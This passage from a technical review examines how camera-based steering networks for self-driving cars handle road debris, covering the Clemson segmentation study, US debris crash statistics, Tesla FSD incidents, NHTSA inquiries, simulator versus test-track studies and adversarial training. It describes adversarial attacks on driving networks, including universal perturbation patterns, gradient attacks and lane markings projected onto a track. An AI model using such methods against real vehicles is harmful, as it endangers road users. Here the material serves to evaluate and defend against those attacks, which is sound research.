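A defence against perturbations could therefore make a network worse at avoiding debris. A defence that guaranteed nearly constant steering for any image change with an L2 norm up to 13 would also guarantee that the network hardly reacted to the box at 20 metres. A weaker guarantee could still delay the reaction, because the same box at 60 metres has an L2 norm of only about 4. Some defences would not have this effect. A guarantee limited to changes of 8 brightness steps per pixel would not cover the box, which changes some pixels by more than that, and cropping out roadside billboards does not hide an object in the lane. The conflict is a deduction from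 how such defences work, not a measured result.

### A plastic bag, a painted box and a real box

An empty plastic bag in the lane is unfamiliar and clearly visible, but the car should usually drive on, because swerving could take it into another vehicle and sudden braking could cause a rear-end crash. Xu and colleagues asked their raters to deduct points for unnecessary braking as well as for unsafe paths. A system therefore needs to identify objects as well as locate them. Islam and colleagues scored hazards with a formula that depends only on position, so it would give a bag and a box in the same place the same score.

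A realistic picture of a box painted on the road should also have no lasting effect on the steering. From one viewpoint, though, the picture and a real box could produce nearly identical images, and a single-image network would then have to give nearly the same steering angle for both. A network that uses a sequence of images could in principle tell them apart, because a real box, unlike a flat picture, hides the road behind it. Such a picture might also fool a human driver, and nobody has to optimise it against a particular network.

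The car must steer around the real box or stop. A network trained to ignore anything unusual in the lane would drive into the box, while one trained to avoid everything unusual would swerve needlessly for the bag and the picture. A driver who is unsure what lies ahead can slow down and look again, but a network that outputs only a steering angle cannot.

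## What experiments and road incidents show about debris and roadblocks

Islam and colleagues at Clemson University tested a steering network on debris in Webots, a robot simulator, and then added a second network to mark the debris for the first. This reduced steering error by 21%, which they reported as a 21% improvement in avoiding hazards.

### A simulated road with debris in the lane

The simulated road was 1,663 metres long, with two lanes in each direction, 16 curves and two intersections. The team placed rocks, wooden boxes, oil barrels, pallets and sections of pipe at random along it and added six other vehicles. They recorded 1,390 images with matching steering angles, set aside a fifth for validation, and doubled both sets by adding copies that were rotated, mirrored or changed in brightness. Of the resulting 2,224 training images, 468 contained hazards.

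That is very little data for a network with nearly 8 million weights, about 3,600 for every training image. By comparison, NVIDIA's 72 hours of driving, sampled at ten images a second, would give at most 2.6 million images for DAVE-2's 250,000 weights. Islam and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting, which is when a network memorises its training images instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. But their validation images came from the same simulation as the training images, so this was a weak check.

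For the final test, the team ran a second simulation with all the debris in the middle of the driving lane, and a person drove the route to provide the reference steering. The text describes 104 test images, but the paper's data summary lists 52 collected images. The same augmentation doubled that number by adding mirrored or brightened copies, which show no new encounters with debris. Many of the 52 probably show the same object from successive distances, so the number of separate obstacles may be much smaller.

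### Marking the hazard for the network

The team trained three versions of the steering network. The plain version received only the camera image, and nothing marked the hazards in its training images.

The other two versions used a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to a category and so can outline an object. The team labelled hazards by hand and trained this network to find them. Software then blended its output with the camera image:

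I = (1 − T) · I_original + T · I_segmented

Here *T* is a threat value between 0 and 1. At 0, the steering network receives the ordinary camera image, and at 1 it receives only the segmented one.

In one version, radar supplied the threat value. If an object is *x* metres ahead and *y* metres to the side, the software calculates

r = √[((60 − x)/60)² + ((3.7 − y)/3.7)²]

and rescales *r* to run from 0 to 1. The limits are the radar's 60-metre range and the width of a lane. An object beyond either limit gets a threat value of zero.

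Suppose the rescaling runs from zero to √2, the largest value the formula can give. A box straight ahead at 30 metres has a threat value of 0.79. The value is still 0.71 at 60 metres but zero at 61, so the image reaching the steering network changes abruptly when the box comes within range. A box 5 metres ahead but a full lane's width to the side has a threat value of 0.65, even though a car that stays in its lane will miss it. The formula adds forward and sideways closeness, so an object that is close in only one direction still gets a high threat value.

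The camera-only version calculates the threat value without radar. It finds the hazard pixel nearest the bottom centre of the image, divides its distance from that point by the distance from that point to a top corner, and subtracts the result from 1. In the 400 × 600 images, a hazard straight ahead and 200 rows above the bottom edge scores 0.6. The method treats height in the image as distance along the road, so a hill can change the threat value even when the object is no nearer.

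Blending may also fade the lane markings when the car has to move sideways. At a threat value of 0.79, the original image makes up only 21% of the picture, so the markings lose most of their contrast unless the segmented image also shows them.

### What the Clemson results support

| Measure | Camera image only | Segmentation and radar | Segmentation, camera only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering RMSE on test images | baseline | 21% lower | 18% lower |
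| Steering output at one moment near debris | 5.2° | 11.7° | 9.28° |
| Trajectory RMSE over about ten seconds | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

*Results reported by Islam and colleagues.*

The angles in the second row are the networks' outputs, converted from a scale of −0.5 to +0.5 into −25 to +25 degrees. The paper calls them driving directions, but they do not measure where the car was pointing. It also defines positive values as steering right, then describes these positive values as steering left. Whichever direction is correct, both networks with segmentation came closer to the human's steering than the plain one did. The plain network's weak swerve could come from averaging over different drivers' choices or from a shortage of training data.

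The trajectory figures compare each car's sideways position with the human driver's over the same stretch. The network seems to have been driving in this test, which would make it closed-loop. The paper gives no unit, but if the values are in metres, the plain network was typically half a metre from the human's path and the radar version 7 centimetres.

Steering error is again a poor predictor of where the car ends up. The two versions with segmentation differed by only three percentage points in steering error, but the camera-only version had more than three times the trajectory error of the radar version.

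Islam and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the camera-only version performs as well as the one with radar. They base this on a t-test, which found that the plain network's path differed significantly from the human's but found no significant difference for the other two. A paired t-test checks whether the average difference is zero, so a car that strayed half a metre left and then half a metre right could pass it. Positions recorded moments apart are also not independent samples. And failing to detect a difference doesn't show that two paths are equally good.

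The abstract says that the new system improves the car's ability to avoid a potential hazard by 21%, and the conclusion describes this as a gain in safety. But all three cars avoided the hazard in the trajectory test, so there was no collision for the new system to prevent. The plain network steered closer to the debris, which might have caused a collision with a wider object or at a higher speed, but the experiment didn't vary either.

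The study also does not test its premise that a hazard missing from the training data can make a network steer wrongly. All three networks trained on images with hazards, and the paper mentions no new kinds of object in the second simulation. A test would need either a network trained without debris or a kind of debris absent from the training data, and enough encounters to count collisions.

The experiment also did not include a roadblock. The object was in one lane of a road with two lanes in each direction, so the car had room to steer around it. The result is still useful because, in this simulator, marking the hazard in the image helped a small network follow a person's swerve more closely.

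### How debris crashes hurt people

The Clemson paper opens with figures for road hazards in the United States from 2011 to 2014, giving 50,658 crashes, 9,805 injuries and 125 deaths. *The Prevalence of Motor Vehicle Crashes Involving Road Debris, United States, 2011-2014* (Tefft, 2016), the source of these figures, gives them as annual averages, so the Clemson paper's totals are too low by a factor of four. The four-year totals are about 203,000 crashes, 39,000 injuries and 500 deaths. AAA (2016), the motoring organisation whose research foundation published the study, announced nearly the same totals.

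*The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025) provides newer estimates from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. It uses 901 Michigan police reports to find what share of suspected debris crashes actually involved debris, then applies those shares to national crash data for 2018 to 2023.

| Type of crash | Crashes | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle struck a falling object, or the object struck it | 139,701 | 101 | 0.7 |
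| Vehicle struck an object lying in the road | 145,436 | 122 | 0.8 |
| Vehicle crashed after avoiding an object | 34,586 | 210 | 6.1 |

*Six-year US estimates from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. The death rates are calculated from them.*

About a tenth of the crashes followed an attempt to avoid debris, but these crashes accounted for nearly half of the deaths. Tefft found the same pattern in the earlier data and suggested that it arose because drivers who swerved often rolled over or hit trees, barriers or other vehicles.

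These figures don't prove that hitting debris is safer than swerving. Crash data leave out drivers who swerve successfully, and drivers may swerve more often for large objects that would have killed them. The estimate of deaths after avoidance is also imprecise, ranging from 21 to 49 a year. But the pattern does show a gap in the Clemson measurements, because steering error measures how closely a network copies a person's swerve and doesn't measure whether the next lane is empty or whether the car stays under control afterwards.

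The new estimate of 72 deaths a year is well below the earlier 125, but the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety warns against comparing the two, because the earlier study reviewed only 132 crashes and could not adjust for severity. Debris was less common in severe crashes than in minor ones with similar characteristics. The lower estimate is therefore not evidence that roads became safer. Both studies exclude debris in work zones, so they provide little information about construction barriers and closed lanes.

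Vehicle parts, overwhelmingly tyres, accounted for 29% of the debris crashes in the Michigan sample, and large cargo such as sofas and mattresses for 19%. The five objects in the Clemson simulation include no tyres or furniture. Pallets belong to a group of tools and building materials that accounted for 9% of the crashes. A network could therefore learn to avoid the simulated objects without having been trained on the most common debris on real roads.

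### The metal ramp and other road tests

In September 2025, two Tesla enthusiasts set out across the United States in a nearly new Model Y using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a person supervises. *Tesla Fan Attempts Coast-To-Coast FSD Drive* (Dnistran, 2025) reports that after about 60 miles, FSD drove the car into a metal ramp at roughly 75 mph without braking or swerving, and the car briefly left the ground.

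The people in the car saw the object before the car hit it. Landymore, in *Tesla Fans Try Coast-to-Coast Self-Driving Trip, Crash Almost Immediately*, describes a video in which the passenger says it looks like roadkill. The driver intervened only after the impact. Carscoops suggests he was waiting for the system to steer around the object.

Dnistran writes that the trip started in San Diego, while Carscoops says Los Angeles, and Landymore calls the object a girder rather than a ramp. Nobody was hurt. The collision sheared a suspension bracket, among other damage. The repair estimate was more than $22,000, but about $17,000 of that was for a battery whose error codes showed a fault from well before the collision, so the estimate overstates the damage the ramp did.

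At 75 mph, the car would have covered 33.5 metres a second and needed about 80 metres to stop, assuming hard braking on dry asphalt at 7 metres per second squared. Moving 1.5 metres sideways at a moderate 3 metres per second squared would have taken about one second and 34 metres, before the car began to straighten up. In the 640-pixel-wide image from the earlier box example, an object 20 centimetres high would be less than two pixels tall at 80 metres. Tesla's cameras have higher resolution, but a low object on a fast road is still hard for any camera system to detect in time.

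The car-review company Edmunds found a similar weakness in its own 2026 Model Y. Jalopnik's *Tesla Influencers Attempt Coast-To-Coast FSD Trip. They Don't Make It Very Far* reports that the car would not avoid debris in the road, and the tester had to steer around it. Jalopnik does not give the car's speed, the type of debris or the number of attempts. Because the tester took over, nobody knows whether the car would have reacted later. Edmunds drove the car for more than 4,000 miles, and its *Is Our Tesla Model Y's Full Self-Driving Tech Really Worth $8,000?* reports that staff had mixed opinions of FSD.

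Older versions of the software sometimes avoided debris. InsideEVs describes an owner's tests of FSD Beta v11 in which the car avoided a tyre, whether lying flat or rolling. Electrek reports on an even earlier video in which a car moved slightly to one side to pass debris.

A system could have a handful of successes like these and still have a high failure rate. If it hit one obstacle in 20, it would still avoid ten in a row about 60% of the time. Dnistran quotes Guy Mangiamele of AMCI Testing, a firm that drove more than 1,000 miles with FSD in 2024, as saying that the system may handle a situation correctly many times, often at the same spot, and then fail for no apparent reason. Videos are also a selected sample, because people post the striking ones. Estimating a failure rate would require counting every encounter with debris, including the uneventful ones.

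Tesla's published safety measures don't include that count. *Article 39*, a document supporting Tesla's application for European approval, reports 74% to 84% fewer automatic emergency-braking events with FSD than with manual driving in Teslas that have active safety features, and 55% to 75% fewer episodes of high sideways acceleration. Neither measure counts a car that drives straight over a ramp without braking or swerving.

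The same document reports lower collision rates, which are more relevant, but doesn't count collisions with debris separately. Tesla acknowledges that its comparisons don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the frequency of construction zones. Drivers may choose to switch FSD on when the road is easy. In June 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) sent the US road-safety regulator a letter that cited a Reuters investigation and called Tesla's safety statistics misleading and incomplete.

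### Why the ramp collision does not reveal its cause

Only a general description of FSD's design is public. Tesla says the system uses eight cameras and a neural network that learns to imitate good human driving. It also says the car's trajectory comes from "continuous probabilistic optimization" and the system can shift sideways to pass objects. This makes FSD closer to a trajectory planner than to a steering network like DAVE-2, and it also controls speed, so its failures are not direct evidence about steering networks.

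*Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* quotes the US regulator's summary, which describes a system that relies exclusively on cameras and plans a path based on traffic controls, vehicles, pedestrians and the roadway. The summary doesn't mention debris, but a single sentence is weak evidence of what the network can detect. The *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* page of Tesla's owner's manual lists debris in the road and construction zones among the situations that can cause difficulty.

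At least four different faults could have sent the car over the ramp:

- The network did not detect the ramp.
- It detected the ramp but treated it as harmless, much as the passenger did at first.
- It recognised a solid object but rated staying in the lane as safer than swerving or braking hard at 75 mph.
- It chose a path around the ramp too late for the car to follow it.

The first three explanations would look the same from inside the car, and the fourth would look nearly the same. Averaging left and right swerves is another possible explanation, but it applies to networks that output a single average, and Tesla's description suggests that FSD weighs alternatives.

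The car's screen also doesn't reliably show which objects influenced the steering. Another page of Tesla's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, warns that the display may not show everything the system takes into account. In the early video that Electrek described, the car steered around debris that did not appear on the screen. An object that does appear there may also have had no effect on the steering.

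Engineers with the recorded camera images and the exact software version could run the images through the network again with the ramp edited out. If the planned path stayed the same, the ramp had no influence on it. If the path changed, the network had responded to the ramp, and the engineers could then look for why the response was too weak or too late. The press accounts of the collision contain no such data.

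Even when a company confirms that its system was active, it may disclose little else. In *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, Lambert (2026) reports on a fatal crash on Route 55. Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was engaged, but the data was redacted.

Tesla has also changed the software since the ramp collision. *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, reports that version 15, which Tesla began releasing in late 2026, updates the whole driving network and should better detect foreign objects on the road. Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of safety-critical situations that require the driver to intervene, but it has not explained how it calculated this figure, which is not specific to debris.

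### What US regulators have investigated

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, can demand records that outsiders cannot see. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reports that NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes involving driver assistance. NHTSA's broader inquiries into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system have mostly concerned problems other than debris.

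The most advanced of these investigations is about visibility. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 and later upgraded it to an engineering analysis after counting nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA (2026) says the analysis will focus on whether FSD detects when its view of the road is degraded and warns the driver in time. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, and Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes it as the step that usually comes before a recall.

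NHTSA found that, in the crashes it had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, failed to give an alert, or both. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes this finding and the agency's belief that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes. The finding matters for obstacles because a camera blinded by glare cannot detect a box. The finding doesn't explain the ramp collision, in which the object was clearly visible on video.

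On 2 July 2026 NHTSA (2026) was still requesting information from Tesla for this analysis. A chronology in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* runs to October 2026 and lists no recall resulting from the analysis.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened a separate inquiry, covering about 2.9 million vehicles, into traffic violations such as running red lights (NHTSA, 2025). In a follow-up letter that December, the agency asked about its concerns with how FSD responds to traffic signals, signs and lane markings (NHTSA, 2025). In September 2026 it began examining how Tesla certified its Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel (NHTSA, 2026). The following month it began reviewing whether to grant an outside petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis speed in school zones (NHTSA, 2026).

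None of these inquiries has road debris as its stated subject. That doesn't show that FSD handles debris well, because the agency relies partly on complaints and crash reports and may never learn of a car that hits a tyre and drives on.

Road closures have received more attention, but mainly in connection with Autopilot, Tesla's older, separate driver-assistance product. Digital Trends reports that NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after 11 crashes at emergency scenes marked by warning lights, flares or cones. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles to strengthen driver alerts and restrict access for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The remedy addressed whether a driver would intervene at a roadblock, not whether the software could recognise one. NHTSA opened a review of the remedy four months after the recall, citing further crashes.

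On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closure of all four lanes of a freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. Cones, flares and emergency lights marked the closure. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was active.

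## Whether simulator results hold on a test track

A road crash rarely shows what the network was responding to, so most of what researchers know about attacks on a moving car comes from simulators. Simulated cameras produce cleaner images than real ones, and a simulated car may respond to steering commands without delay. In what they describe as the first such study, Stocco and colleagues ran the same tests on a small physical car and a simulated copy. Adversarial attacks caused fewer failures on the track than in simulation, while blur and altered lighting caused more.

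### A small car and its simulated copy

The physical car was a Donkey Car, an open-source electric model at 1:16 scale. It drove on a track 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, with three right-hand bends and one left-hand bend. At the top speed of 5 km/h, a lap took about eight seconds. The team rebuilt the room in a simulator, with a photograph of the real track as the road and a simulated camera matched to the real one. The networks steered in both settings, so every test was closed-loop.

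A person drove 30 laps in each setting, and the team trained DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch separately on each set of recordings, producing six networks. Each network then drove 50 laps of the track it was trained on without leaving it.

The simulator records the car's exact position, but the physical car had no sensor to measure its position. So the team estimated its cross-track error, the sideways distance from the middle of the track, by running the camera images through another neural network. For images taken at known positions, the estimates were wrong by 2.3 centimetres on average. The car counted as off the track when it was more than 26 centimetres from the middle.

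In normal driving, Stocco and colleagues found no significant difference between the steering angles in the simulator and on the test track. The paths did differ, and the physical car made sharper and more frequent corrections. This is possible because the comparison didn't account for the order of the steering angles, and the same angles in a different order produce a different path. The researchers suggest that noisier images and the delay between a steering command and the car's response caused the rougher driving.

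### Universal patterns on the track

The team attacked the networks with the kind of universal perturbation that Wu and colleagues had tried in Udacity's simulator. One fixed pattern pushed the steering left and another pushed it right. The team applied each pattern at two strengths, either for the whole lap or only near a bend, which gave 12 one-lap runs per network in each setting.

| Network | Failures in simulation | Failures on the track |
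|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Chauffeur | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Epoch | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Total | 32 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

*Runs in which the car left the track under attack, added up from the results of Stocco and colleagues.*

On the physical car, as in the simulator, software added the patterns to the camera images. These runs therefore tested whether a digital attack still works with a real camera and real steering, but not whether a printed pattern would work.

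Stocco and colleagues attribute the lower failure rate on the track to its noisier and more varied images. In their view, a simulator's pixel values are more predictable and therefore easier to attack. But Chauffeur accounts for eight of the ten extra failures in simulation, and the track and the simulator used different Chauffeur networks. Two networks with the same design can learn different weights, so the one on the track may have been harder to fool.

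The patterns may also have differed in strength. The team computed them separately for each network, using a method that searches for the weakest pattern that reverses the steering. If it took a stronger pattern to reverse the steering of the simulated Chauffeur than that of the physical one, the attack in simulation was also stronger.

The protection could also have come from training on real images rather than from being tested on them, since a network that learns from noisy images may rely less on fine detail. If so, a network trained in a simulator and then moved to a real car would lack this protection. Running one network in both settings, or training several copies for each, would help distinguish these explanations.

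No attack had a worse outcome on the track than in simulation, and the team concludes that developers can reliably test adversarial attacks in simulation alone. The evidence for this is weak because only four attacked runs, all by Chauffeur, succeeded in simulation, and only those runs test whether success in simulation predicts success on the track.

### Blur, lighting and other corruptions

The team also tested 19 ordinary image corruptions, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, at five strengths each. Software again altered the images, both in simulation and on the track. Testing three networks took 285 runs in each setting. The 72 attacked runs brought the study's total to 642 laps.

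| Corruption | Runs per setting | Failures in simulation | Failures on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 45 | 43 |
| Blur | 75 | 54 | 62 |
| Weather | 60 | 56 | 53 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 27 | 38 |
| Reduced resolution | 45 | 15 | 10 |
| Total | 285 | 197 | 206 |

*Runs in which the car left the track with corrupted images, added up from the results of Stocco and colleagues.*

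The totals differ by only nine runs, which could easily be chance, especially since the team ran each test once. Blur and lighting changes caused more failures on the track, while the other three groups caused slightly fewer. Epoch also went against the overall trend, failing 77 times in simulation and 72 times on the track.

The difference is much clearer for serious failures. The car left the track and could not get back in 152 runs in simulation and 191 on the physical track. Brief departures fell from 45 in simulation to 15 on the physical track, but these counts are less certain. The physical car's position was estimated, and a small error could hide a short trip over the edge but would be unlikely to hide a car that never returned.

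Stocco and colleagues suggest that the simulator leaves out real-world details that contribute to failures. A real camera already adds some blur and picks up changes in light, and an artificial corruption adds to these. That would fit the results for blur and lighting, but not those for noise, which caused slightly fewer failures on the track than in the simulator. The objection about separately trained networks also applies here.

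A simulator can predict the overall failure rate fairly well and still be wrong about a particular kind of blur. The team scored each run by whether the car recovered and how early it left the track. Scores in the simulator and on the test track matched in 58% of the corruption tests. The car did worse on the test track in 27% and worse in the simulator in 15%.

### Using uncertainty to choose physical tests

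Physical tests are slow, so the team repeated only some of the successful simulated runs on the track. They used Monte Carlo dropout to estimate the network's uncertainty in simulation and selected the runs with above-median uncertainty.

The team applied this rule to 86 tests that had succeeded in simulation. It selected 42, of which 21 failed on the track. Four of the 44 skipped tests also failed. Skipping 44 at random would have missed about 13 of the 25 physical failures, so high uncertainty was a fairly useful guide to which tests were risky. Cross-track error in simulation was not.

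The paper reports 5% missed failures, but that figure divides the four misses by all 86 tests. The rule missed 16% of the 25 physical failures. The claimed saving of about 13 hours is also too high, because skipping 44 tests at the paper's average of five minutes each saves less than four hours. The rule skips about half the tests because its cut-off is the median, and a stricter limit on missed failures would save less time.

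### Combining two simulators

Another approach is to use two simulators and trust a predicted failure only when it occurs in both. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) tested this with BeamNG and Udacity, two general-purpose simulators with different physics. They trained each network on equal numbers of images from every simulator, so the same weights drove in all of them. This avoids the main objection to comparing simulation with the track.

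The team used an automatic search to generate 10,260 test roads, looking for ones that would make the car leave its lane. They grouped the roads by the number and sharpness of their bends and calculated the share of failures in each group. They then multiplied the shares from the two simulators:

p = p₁ × p₂

The combined prediction multiplies the failure rates from the two simulators, so if the car fails on every road in a group in Udacity but on none in BeamNG, the prediction is zero. In one such group, made up of roads with three bends, the car also had no failures in the target simulator, so the rule correctly removed a false alarm. The product is not a realistic failure rate, though, because if the car fails on half the roads in both simulators, the formula gives a quarter.

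| Network and training images | BeamNG | Udacity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, plain | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Chauffeur, plain | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Epoch, plain | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| DAVE-2, made to look real | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Chauffeur, made to look real | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Epoch, made to look real | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

*Correlation between predicted failures and failures in the target simulator, as measured by Biagiola and colleagues. "Plain" images come straight from the simulators.*

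Combining the two simulators gave the highest correlation in four of the six cases, but two of those gains were tiny. For Epoch with realistic images, the combination did worse than either simulator alone. When the team predicted failures from how far the car strayed from the lane centre, BeamNG alone had a higher correlation than the combination in all six cases. Using two simulators mostly protects developers from relying on the worse one, which they may not be able to identify in advance.

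Biagiola and colleagues used the Donkey Car simulator as the target instead of the physical car, so their study does not show that two simulators can predict physical failures. They defend this choice by citing Stocco and colleagues, who found that steering angles matched in simulation and on the track. But the paths differed in that comparison, and a car's path determines whether it leaves its lane. The correlations were also lower with realistic images, which are closer to what a physical car's camera records.

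Requiring two simulators to agree removes false alarms, but it also hides a real danger that only one of them reproduces. The test roads contained no adversarial patterns or debris, so the results do not show whether two simulators would agree about those. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes further lane-keeping tests with pairs drawn from the BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey Car simulators.

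### Attacks on two small robots

In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared attacks on images with attacks on a network's output, using only physical vehicles. They used a JetRacer, which steers with its front wheels like a car, and a Yahboom X3, whose special wheels let it move in any direction. They published measurements only from the Yahboom, so their results do not cover a vehicle that steers like a car.

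The network outputs a point in the image to aim for, and separate software turns that point into a steering command. The team ran ten trials per attack, each with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack. They measured how far the steering command differed from its average in normal driving.

| Condition | Steering deviation | Change in frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.02 | none |
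| Added delay | 0.07 | −75% |
| Dropped frames | 0.08 | −75% |
| Random noise in the image | 0.20 | −1% |
| Single-step gradient attack | 0.27 | −21% |
| Projected lane lines | 0.27 | +4% |
| Synthetic road image | 0.34 | −1% |
| Iterative gradient attack | 0.42 | −69% |
| Altered network output | 0.72 | about 0% |

*Average results on the Yahboom, as measured by Nguyen and colleagues. The steering deviation is in the command's own units, not degrees.*

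A projector shone false lane markings onto the track ahead of the robot. An attacker needs no access to the vehicle's software or knowledge of its network, which follows the false markings as it would real ones. The false markings shifted the steering as much as the single-step gradient attack did. However, the team controlled the lighting, and sunlight on a real road would make the markings much fainter.

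A person looking at the image would see the changes made by the two gradient attacks. The stated limit on pixel changes was 1 in normalised units, where one unit is the typical spread of pixel values in a large image collection. That is about 57 brightness steps out of 255, roughly seven times the limit of 8 used in many digital attacks.

The iterative attack began with random noise inside this budget and then took ten steps of 0.01 each, which together could change a pixel value by at most 0.1, or about 6 brightness levels. If the random start drew evenly from the whole range, it changed each value by about 29 levels on average, so most of the visible change was noise.

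Noise may not have caused most of the steering deviation. In a network that only computes a weighted sum of its inputs, with an image the size of the Yahboom's, the ten gradient steps would have nearly 70 times the effect of the random start. But that comparison holds only for small changes, and this noise was strong. Random noise alone, at a strength the paper does not state, produced a deviation of 0.20, nearly half that of the iterative attack. A trial with the random start and no gradient steps would have shown how much each contributed.

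The settings are also uncertain. In a log excerpt from an iterative attack, the budget is 0.3 instead of 1, which would cut the average random change to about 9 brightness steps.

The single-step attack's effect is even harder to distinguish from that of random noise. The attack moved every pixel value by the full budget in the direction of the gradient, yet it had less effect than the iterative attack. Given the spread of its ten trials, its average deviation could plausibly be between 0.19 and 0.35, which overlaps with the range of 0.16 to 0.23 for random noise.

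Calculating the iterative attack on the robot's own computer cut the frame rate by 69%, which would reduce 30 images a second to about nine. At 1.5 metres a second, the robot would then travel 16 centimetres between images instead of 5. The lower frame rate could affect the robot's path, but it probably explains little of the measured steering deviation, because delaying or dropping frames reduced the frame rate even more and changed the steering by less than 0.1.

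The study did not measure whether the robot left its lane. Its steering measure also ignores direction. Nguyen and colleagues report that the iterative attack often made the steering swing rapidly left and right, which might only make a vehicle weave.

### What a small car leaves out

A small car can reveal problems caused by real cameras, motors and delays, but it cannot reproduce the forces on a road vehicle at speed. The bicycle model shows why, assuming a wheelbase of 2.8 metres for the full-size vehicle and 17.5 centimetres for the 1:16 scale car.

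At 1.4 metres a second, the small car covers eight wheelbases every second, as a full-size car does at 50 mph. With the same road-wheel angle and frame rate, the two would follow paths of the same shape and record the same number of images along the way, so in this respect the slow model car is a reasonable stand-in for a fast road car.

If the front wheels turn 10 degrees, the small car needs a sideways acceleration of about a fifth of gravity to follow the turn. The full-size car at 50 mph would need 16 times as much, more than three times gravity, and would skid. It would have to slow to about 12.5 mph to match the small car's sideways acceleration. A large steering error that puts the small car into a controlled turn could therefore make a full-size car lose control at speed.

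Stocco and colleagues also gave the networks on the small car an unusually narrow task, training and testing them on the same 11-metre track with no traffic. Thirty laps at top speed would supply only about 5,000 images. A network trained in only one room may rely on details of that room and fail when a corruption hides them, so its failure rate is weak evidence of how often a network trained on thousands of roads would fail.

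Nguyen and colleagues found that the robots' control became less stable above 3 metres a second even without an attack, which made the effect of an attack harder to detect.

### Tests with full-size cars

Published tests with full-size cars usually don't cover the whole problem. In Zhou and colleagues' billboard test, a person drove the car. Sato and colleagues fed their car a stored attack. Tencent's stickers misled a commercial system whose design is not public.

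Cost is one reason some attacks are tested only in simulation. *AD²*, which attacks two end-to-end driving systems in the CARLA simulator, calls similar tests with a real vehicle expensive and leaves them for later work. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a patch attack from one physical vehicle on another, but in two indoor settings.

Steering networks have driven full-size cars in difficult conditions with no attacker involved. In *Multimodal End-to-End Learning for Autonomous Steering in Adverse Road and Weather Conditions* (2020), networks steered a car at 25 to 40 km/h on a road with unclear markings and on a hilly gravel road. The safety driver took over whenever the steering seemed unreliable, so the tests don't show whether the network would have recovered. The number of takeovers also depends on how cautious the driver is, and the researchers estimate an error of about one takeover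 from this alone.

The clearest case of simulator results not holding for a full-size car comes from NVIDIA. In mid-2019 its network, which by then planned trajectories, kept improving in the company's simulator while its driving on real roads became less stable. Bojarski and colleagues traced the problem to how the simulator made its images.

Like NVIDIA's 2016 simulator, this one warped recorded video to match the simulated car's position. The distortion disappeared when the car returned to the path the human drove. NVIDIA had warped its training images in the same way, with the human's path as the correct answer. The network had learned to steer in whatever direction reduced the distortion. This worked very well in the simulator but did not work at all on a road, where the camera images are not warped.

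The engineers became suspicious when networks trained only to stay in their lane performed perfect lane changes in simulation. The recordings for those tests included human lane changes by accident, and the networks were following them. To measure the fault, the team recorded the same stretch of the Garden State Parkway twice, once with the driver near the left edge of the lane and once near the right. They then calculated

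score = ½ |(y_L − ȳ)/h_L + (y_R − ȳ)/h_R| × 100%

Here h_L and h_R are the human driver's average distances from the lane centre in the two recordings, with left positive and right negative. The simulated car's distances are y_L and y_R, and ȳ is their average. A network that follows the road takes the same line both times and scores zero. If the human drives one metre to the left and then one metre to the right, and the network drifts half a metre left and then half a metre right, it scores 50%.

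NVIDIA's networks often scored above 50%. The team retrained them to follow the centre of the lane instead of the human driver's path. Human drivers wander around the centre, so the distortion no longer reliably indicated the correct path. Scores fell below 5%, and the retrained networks drove well on the road.

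## Methods for preventing or catching wrong steering

NVIDIA fixed its network by changing its training data. Some defences against adversarial inputs also change the training data, while others leave the network unchanged and add monitoring software or a second system that can brake. Cropping the image makes billboard attacks less effective, and hazard segmentation may help with debris, but neither stops an attacker who edits the camera's pixels.

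### Adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks a network while it learns. At each step, software looks for the most harmful change to the image within the perturbation budget ε. Training then moves the network's output back towards the angle the human driver chose. Instead of the ordinary squared error, it minimises

(1/*n*) Σᵢ max [f(xᵢ + η) − θᵢ]²

where the maximum covers every change η with ‖η‖ ≤ ε, and θᵢ is the driver's angle for image *i*. Finding the true maximum takes too long, so the software approximates it with a gradient attack, which still makes each training step several times as expensive.

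In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) measured how adversarial training affects driving. They trained networks to predict road curvature from camera images, with the limit on adversarial changes to the images ranging from 0 to 8 brightness steps. Each network then steered a simulated car through 200 runs in summer and winter, the seasons in its training data, and 200 in autumn or at night. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road.

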